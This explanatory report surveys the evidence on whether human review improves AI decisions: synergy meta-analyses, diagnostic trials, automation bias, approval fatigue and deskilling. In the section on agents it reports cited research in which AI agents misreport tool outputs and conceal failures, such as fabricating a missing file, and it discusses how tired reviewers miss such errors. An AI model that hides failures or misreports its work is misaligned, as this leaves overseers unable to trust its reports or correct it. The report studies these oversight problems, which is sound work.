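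*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that handing cases over to a person raises overall accuracy if and only if the person is more accurate than the AI on those cases. An officer who is less accurate than the AI on average can therefore still raise overall accuracy by doing better on the difficult cases, and one who is more accurate on average may add nothing if the AI hands over the wrong cases.

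### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a patient would improve or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the rules did at least as well as the clinicians.

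Meehl also gave the classic argument for letting a person override the rule. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The roofer's injury is a fact of the same kind. But people may find such exceptions too often. If most of the special facts that seem to justify overrides don't predict anything, f goes up faster than d.

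Inconsistency is another reason why experts are less accurate than formulas. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who were distinguishing psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality test. He built a statistical model of how each clinician usually weighed the answers. The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied. They had no extra information, but they weighed the answers the same way every time, unaffected by lapses or changes of mood. A loan officer who approves a case on Monday and would decline an identical one on Friday must be wrong on one of those days.

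The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated the results of letting it decide instead. Crime in this study chiefly meant failing to return to court. Using the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent at the same jailing rate, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

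A simulation like this has the same gap as the bank's records, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round this by comparing lenient and strict judges who had received similar cases. Their figures also describe an algorithm that decides alone, whereas courts generally give judges a risk score and let them decide. Kentucky did this, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a 2018 study by Stevenson found that judges there adjusted to the tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. An algorithm's advantage over people may therefore largely disappear when people decide how much weight to give it.

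### What the experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. To be included, an experiment had to report how well the people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. These results can be used to test for augmentation, where a person with AI beats the person alone, and for synergy, where the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

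The three researchers have since automated the work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for new papers, read them and extract the results on a regular schedule. It covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. The October 2026 run drew on 420 papers.

Both analyses report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If unaided loan officers average 80 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 would mean officers with AI average 85 per cent. A negative g means the human-AI combination did worse.

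| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination against the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI clearly helps people do better on average, but the combination does worse on average than whichever of the two is better alone. The synergy figure for 2026 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18, so the shortfall remains, but there is no good evidence that it has grown since 2024. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) had warned in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2024 result might not apply to current systems, because most of the experiments used simple classifiers from before today's leading models. AutoAnalysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

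The two comparisons are relevant to different decisions. A hospital whose doctors work without AI can expect an improvement from giving it to them, and augmentation measures that improvement. A bank whose software already makes the decisions needs the comparison with the AI alone to know what it would gain by adding an officer. If the AI alone does better than the person alone, a negative synergy means that adding the person makes the results worse.

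### What seems to make the difference

The results behind these averages vary widely. In the 2026 run, about 93 per cent of the variation between results comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain these differences.

People gained much more from AI when the AI alone was better than they were, as one would expect, since adopting even some of a stronger system's answers usually helps. But the 2024 analysis found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when the AI is wrong.

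Augmentation was also larger when the AI explained its answers, and smaller among crowdworkers than among other participants. Having the person and the AI handle different parts of the task was associated with better results on both measures. This counts against the human check, in which the reviewer goes over work the AI has already done. But the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and the studies differ in many other ways. For example, experiments that divide the labour may also use tasks that are easy to divide.

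The averages have several other limitations. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a test of the AI alone, and the 54 experiments they come from may not be typical. Leaving out the outliers among them shrinks the synergy figure to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The averages also combine accuracy with other outcomes, such as speed and creative quality, and include tasks such as writing with a chatbot, where people do more than check the AI's decisions. The agents may also have misread some papers, although a second AI model that audited the figures from 30 papers found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

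The test for synergy is also slightly biased against the combination. Experimenters compare its score with the higher of the person's and the AI's scores, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If the person and the AI were equally good and each score averaged 50 participants or runs, picking the higher score would overstate performance by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to explain the whole shortfall.

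*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a person and an AI base their opinions on much of the same information, but the person treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence. For example, a loan officer leans towards refusal because of a weak credit record, then becomes more confident when the AI also recommends refusal. If the AI based its recommendation mainly on the same record, the officer has counted that record twice. In the model, when the overlap is large enough, the best choice is either the person alone or the AI alone, never the person with AI advice.

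### How rarely people are right where AI is wrong

A person can make an AI's decisions more accurate only if the person gets some cases right that the AI gets wrong, and someone can identify those cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how common such cases are. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources on specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. About 420 people recruited online answered the questions without help from the researchers' AI. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, also answered them.

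The researchers dropped one set of questions on which the AI was almost perfect, used part of the rest to tune their method and tested it on the remaining 952. The AI answered 68.9 per cent of those correctly, and the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9 per cent. A computer then chose between the two answers to each question according to how confident each side was. This raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

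The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have reached only about 78 per cent accuracy. Xu and colleagues' figures also imply that the AI was right and the people were wrong on roughly 28 per cent of all questions. Always using the human answer would therefore have introduced about three errors for each one it fixed.

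The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions were in the 8.9 per cent, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is unfortunate because people's errors overlapped least with the AI's on two of the three deception tasks. In one of them, where an assistant posing as a tutor tried to manipulate its user, people were right 83.3 per cent of the time and the AI 81.7 per cent. People tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats.

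The researchers also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7 per cent. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. The help mainly led people to agree with correct answers, which adds little if the AI's answer was going to be used anyway.

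The participants were not chosen for expertise in the subjects, and specialists would surely have done better on the graduate-level science questions. The study was also far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero. But GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a repeat with a current model might leave even fewer errors for people to correct. The proportion of errors a reviewer can correct will depend on the task and the reviewer, and a company can measure it before deciding whether to pay for a check.

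### Doctors with and without AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors each worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and half had only those sources. Other doctors, who did not know which group had written an answer, marked the suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92 per cent.

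This trial supports a narrower conclusion than the one people often draw from it, that doctors get in the way of AI. The AI went through the cases only three times, and its estimated lead over doctors working without it ranged from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 beforehand, while the doctors wrote their own without special training. The doctors also consulted the chatbot as they worked, rather than checking a finished diagnosis. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had already collected and summarised the relevant facts for every case.

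Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients, a task that often has no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, but took about two minutes longer per case.

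Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses during it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were chosen to be difficult. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses for each patient, and included the right one 74.6 per cent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

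When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent where the doctor could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to be a concern. Doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

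The best evidence that AI helps doctors comes from tasks where they look for one particular thing in an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. They were no more likely to raise a false alarm, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In a colonoscopy trial, AI that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

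In terms of the loan formula, the breast-screening doctors raised d without raising f. A radiologist can examine a highlighted patch on a scan directly, whereas a doctor checking a written diagnosis has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. AI that points to evidence seems to have a similar advantage outside medicine. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether creditors had met the legal requirements for winning a case against someone who had not responded. An assistant that cited the relevant passages made them 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26 per cent faster.

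These are all gains over people working without AI. The breast-screening trial had no group of women whose scans were read only by the AI, so it could not measure how much the radiologists added to the AI. That matters mainly to hospitals that are thinking of replacing their radiologists.

### Whether human review makes hiring fairer

Accuracy is hard to define in recruitment because nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. But researchers can measure whether men and women with CVs in the same database have the same chance of hearing from a recruiter. Kaya and Bogers (2026) did this in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could go through the list before searching the database, or search without it.

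The study divides the proportion of available women whom recruiters contacted by the proportion of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be contacted. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. The ratio was 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the AI's list and 0.854 for those who used it and then searched for more candidates.

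Strictly speaking, the human check is the step where recruiters choose from the AI's list. When they used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the AI's top candidates and 0.791 among those the recruiters contacted from it. Their review therefore removed some of the imbalance, but the result was slightly less equal than when recruiters had never looked at the list. The ratio was highest, at 0.876, among the candidates that recruiters who had used the list later found on their own. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking through the recommendations improved this later search.

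Another possible explanation is that the two groups of vacancies were not alike, because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often according to the vacancy's difficulty and industry. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, and a reviewer who can see them might behave differently. The Danish figures show that review can reduce an AI's bias in everyday work, but it may not always do so. In the European Commission's experiments, professionals did not favour the fairer recommendations.

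The ratio also does not measure whether recruiters contacted the right people. It compares everyone in the database, whatever their qualifications, and women and men may look for different jobs. A recruiter could bring the ratio close to 1 by picking names at random.

### The case for testing the team

Some researchers think that human-AI teams have had disappointing results partly because of how developers test AI. The usual benchmark tests a model alone and compares its score with a person's. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so these tests push them to build replacements for people. Developers give less attention to abilities that matter to a human partner, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. The paper proposes scoring people and AI together.

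Haupt and Brynjolfsson made a similar case in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025) for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Haupt adds on a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that such tests could measure both the human time and the computing power a result required. That would help a company compare an AI that needs a long review with one that needs only a quick one.

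The loan formula supports part of this argument, because the error rate after review depends on d and f as well as e. The most accurate AI therefore does not always produce the most accurate decisions. If an AI errs 6 per cent of the time but explains itself so well that the officer catches 80 per cent of its errors and overturns only 1 per cent of its correct decisions, the final error rate is about 2.1 per cent. When the officer from the earlier example reviews the AI that errs only 2 per cent of the time, the final error rate is 5.9 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would fail.

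But the bank could also use the 2 per cent system with no reviewer. It would do slightly better than the well-matched team, without taking up any of the officers' time. A test that scores only teams would not show this. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep standalone tests, and think that a self-driving car, for instance, absolutely needs them. Their wider case for teams rests partly on jobs, wages and human agency, which could justify keeping people involved even where this makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

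Experiments with people tend not to test the AI alone. More than nine in ten of the results in AutoAnalysis only compare people with and without AI. These comparisons can show that AI helps a reviewer, but not that the reviewer makes the AI's decisions more accurate. A company that wants to know whether its human check improves accuracy needs to test people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same cases.

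Team tests require recruiting people, which takes far longer than running a benchmark overnight, and the results vary with the participants' skill. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use standalone tests for basic screening, simulated users while developers are refining a system, and real participants mainly when it is close to release. They concede that simulated users probably understate fatigue and cognitive biases. This is a serious weakness when testing a human check, because a simulated loan officer who never gets tired would catch errors that a real one would miss at the end of a long day.

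## Why reviewers let AI errors through

When the bank's AI wrongly declines the roofer, the records that show the mistake are in the same system as the refusal, and the loan officer has the authority to reverse the decision. The officer may still let the refusal through. Some causes of this lapse take effect within seconds of the officer opening the case, others build up over a day of approvals, and others develop over months or years.

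### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. An officer who opens the case and sees "decline" is likely to read five months of low income as the reason for it. Without the label, the officer might have wondered why income was low in those months.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in medicine. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but was in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

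| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The timing of the AI's suggestion also seems to matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, summarises an August 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to family doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI's help. Both laypeople and doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

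An obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, with discouraging results. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that the system was malfunctioning.

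Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half listened, gave an answer, and could change it after seeing the recommendation.

Overall accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants who rejected its recommendation were always correct. They therefore caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors and let 42 per cent through. Participants who had judged first did worse in that block than those who saw the AI's recommendation first (52 against 65 per cent). With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped.

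The people who judged first also recorded an answer before the AI influenced them. These first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but their final answers got worse, so they often had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in their first answers also fell during the experiment, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

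Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

### Automation bias

Automation bias concerns how much weight people give to a machine's suggestion, whether they see it before or after answering. It can therefore explain why people abandon an answer they have already given, which anchoring alone cannot. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation.

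Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI errors would mislead doctors who had been trained in AI, in a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

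Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning and got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5 per cent of cases. Those who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent and got it right in 76.1 per cent. Only three of the second group's six cases contained a planted error, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop. If the other three cases were unaffected, the doctors still got the leading diagnosis right in roughly 62 per cent of the cases with errors.

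The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped, only that a course of this kind is not enough. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt to the doctor as a further safeguard.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would learn from experience that an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. The doctors chose whether to give each patient the drug, then saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label.

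The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. They later rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The doctors' own choices help to explain the mistake. A typical doctor treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 of them recover, but treated only 17 of the others and saw 12 recover. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but doctors had more memories of the drug working in the first. A doctor could have discovered the error only by comparing recovery rates instead of counting recoveries.

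In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 in one group and 47 in the other, when both ratings should have been zero. Their belief in the drug cannot all be attributed to the AI, because people readily credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no group of doctors saw patients without labels. But the difference between the two ratings does come from the labels.

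The task was artificial, since the doctors had no medical history to consult and Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. But bank staff get even less feedback. They cannot find out whether refused applicants would have repaid a loan, so years of experience may do nothing to correct an officer's trust in the AI's refusals.

Automation bias can also make people miss problems that the AI did not flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's health service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They apparently took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The study was small and included an unusually high proportion of AI errors.

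### Explanations that persuade

Having the AI explain its answers is a popular remedy for automation bias. An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it also makes a wrong answer seem well reasoned. In the skin study that Columbia DBMI summarises, fluent explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. On those figures, the explained advice helps laypeople on balance only if the AI is right more than about three times in five.

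Experienced doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad AI advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students were more easily misled. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. Checks that companies assign to junior staff may therefore miss more errors.

The form of the explanation may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.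 The table shows how often radiologists gave the AI's leading diagnosis as their own. The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was sound and cases where it was faulty.

| Form of the advice | Followed when the AI was right | Followed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. The other two groups' gains were small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the list of five options did the most damage. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists choose from it instead of considering other possibilities.

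The paper also concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors, but its figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94 per cent) than when it was sound (91 per cent), which would be odd if they were checking each step.

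The wrong answers were also few, and they differed between groups. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on seven when its answer was the first item on a list. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it showed no significant benefit on the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The evidence that lists are harmful is therefore stronger than the evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps.

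An explanation may also misrepresent how the AI reached its answer. Sánchez notes that common methods for explaining a prediction only approximate the reasons afterwards, and that two methods can give contradictory reasons for the same prediction. The officer might confirm that "irregular income" is a sensible reason for refusing a loan when the score was actually based on something else in the data.

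### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a human check might get weaker as the machine gets better. She was writing about factories, power stations and aircraft, which engineers had automated because they thought human operators were unreliable. But the engineers could automate only the tasks they knew how to specify, so the operator still had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

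People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may also have no way to tell whether a particular decision is right.

Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than ordinary operation, because the operator does it only when something unusual has happened. But skill fades without practice, and an operator who has only been watching has had none. The operator also lacks the detailed picture of the plant's current state that comes from running it, and has to build one during an emergency.

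Bainbridge pointed out that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had run them by hand, and that the next generation of supervisors would not have this experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. A loan officer who decided applications for 15 years before the AI arrived understands borrowers in ways that a recruit who has only reviewed the AI's decisions may never learn.

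### Attention when errors are rare

The US health research agency AHRQ warns of the same loss of vigilance in medicine: if an AI seldom makes a mistake, clinicians may stop looking closely and miss the few it does make. This could happen quickly to an officer who reviews 240 cases a day. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the officer will see about five errors daily. If it is wrong once in 2,000 cases, the officer will see about one error every eight working days, and careful reading will turn up nothing in between.

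Even an attentive reviewer can miss a fault that is visible only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez explains that clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how the system performed overall. Similarly, a loan officer may find each refusal of a self-employed applicant plausible and never notice that the AI refuses nearly all such applicants.

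### Approval fatigue

AI agents have made it easier to measure approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. A programming agent such as Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one in a thousand commands is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of commands. Anthropic's experiment with planted errors is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17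 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. But fatigue cannot explain why about 83 per cent approved the dangerous command early on. Many testers may never have read the requests, or may not have understood the commands.

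The testers had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the planted command was meant to be obvious, and a real one might not be. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise poor human performance, because it was replacing these requests with its own automated check.

By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Still, people evidently engage when asked about something they have an opinion on, such as how to restructure their program, rather than whether to run one more command in a long series.

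Many users avoid permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written standing permissions, almost all broad enough to allow practically any command.

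People who let an AI agent act without asking for approval may still be supervising it. The gu-log blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval about 20 per cent of the time, while people with more than 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They had shifted from approving each action towards monitoring the agent and intervening. The figures don't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something that can't be recovered.

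### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people stop practising because a machine does the work for them. It threatens human review because a reviewer needs that skill to recognise a wrong answer.

The best direct measurement comes from colonoscopy with AI that highlights possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

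If the AI caused the drop, doctors who had got used to the system were missing growths that they would once have found. But the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and other things at the centres may have changed too. Sánchez also points out that three months is too short to show whether the drop lasts, and that the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have been just as able to spot a growth but less inclined to search for one, because they had come to expect a highlighted box. In that case, the drop should be easier to reverse.

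Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that measured deskilling directly. The evidence that AI makes doctors worse at working without it is therefore much thinner than the evidence that wrong advice misleads them. Nobody seems to have measured the slower effect that Bainbridge predicted, in which new staff never acquire the skill. Measuring it would take years and require a comparison group trained without AI.

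### Why agents are harder to review

A loan officer reviews one decision about one applicant, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the last, and its user may have to approve some of them while the agent is still working. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these conditions worsen nearly every known weakness of human review.

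One difficulty is that the user who must decide whether a step is safe usually also wants the task finished, whereas a loan officer does not receive the loan they are reviewing.

Reviewers also miss errors because there is too much material to check. To follow an agent properly, the user would have to keep track of its plan, its written reasoning, the tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them and the results they return, all of which appear faster than anyone can read. Some of this record can also be false. Agents sometimes make up a tool or misreport what a real one returned, and later steps build on the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not find. A user who reads only the agent's own summary will mistake such a failure for a success.

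Users cope by taking shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These are sensible ways to save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault. The programmers also became less familiar with the code because they had not written it, which made even simple problems harder to fix.

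Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make future agents harder to check. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond to them. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers treat each approval as a sign of good work, training will favour agents that write such summaries, even if the work behind them is unsound and no one intends this result. The paper presents this as a risk and gives no example of it happening in a deployed agent.

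The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. It replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but the growing number of interruptions by experienced Claude Code users suggests that users are adapting somewhat, even if not in the way that permission requests were designed for.

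Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and activity logs would not solve the problem, because people need attention and judgement to use them, and a clearer log does not help someone who is worn out by a long session. They summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes further than the evidence. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the research it draws on concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who reviewed an agent's work. The claim that agents produce more than anyone can check depends much less on psychology and is harder to dispute.

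### How far the experiments carry over

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a reviewer would see at work. In the mammography experiment, 30 per cent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases, and the heart-sound AI ended up wrong every time.

A high error rate in an experiment makes the total damage look larger than it would be in practice, but it doesn't necessarily make the detection rate look too low. People may be more alert when errors are frequent, and so catch a larger share of them than they would if errors were rare. Participants may also be more careful if they know they are being observed. But a doctor in an experiment has no patient to protect and often can't order another test or ask a colleague, which may lower the detection rate. We can't tell from the experiments which effects are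 stronger.

The mammography figures and the trial by Qazi and colleagues compare people who received wrong advice with people who received correct advice. Part of the gap therefore comes from the benefit of good advice, and neither result measures how much worse the doctors did with wrong advice than they would have done unaided. The heart-sound and eye-tracking studies do include an unaided comparison, and in both, people did worse with bad AI output than without AI.

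Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors make diagnoses, reply to such findings that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A study that Sánchez cites supports this. Doctors received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. "Automation bias" may therefore be the wrong name for much of what these experiments measure, since people would also follow a mistaken colleague.

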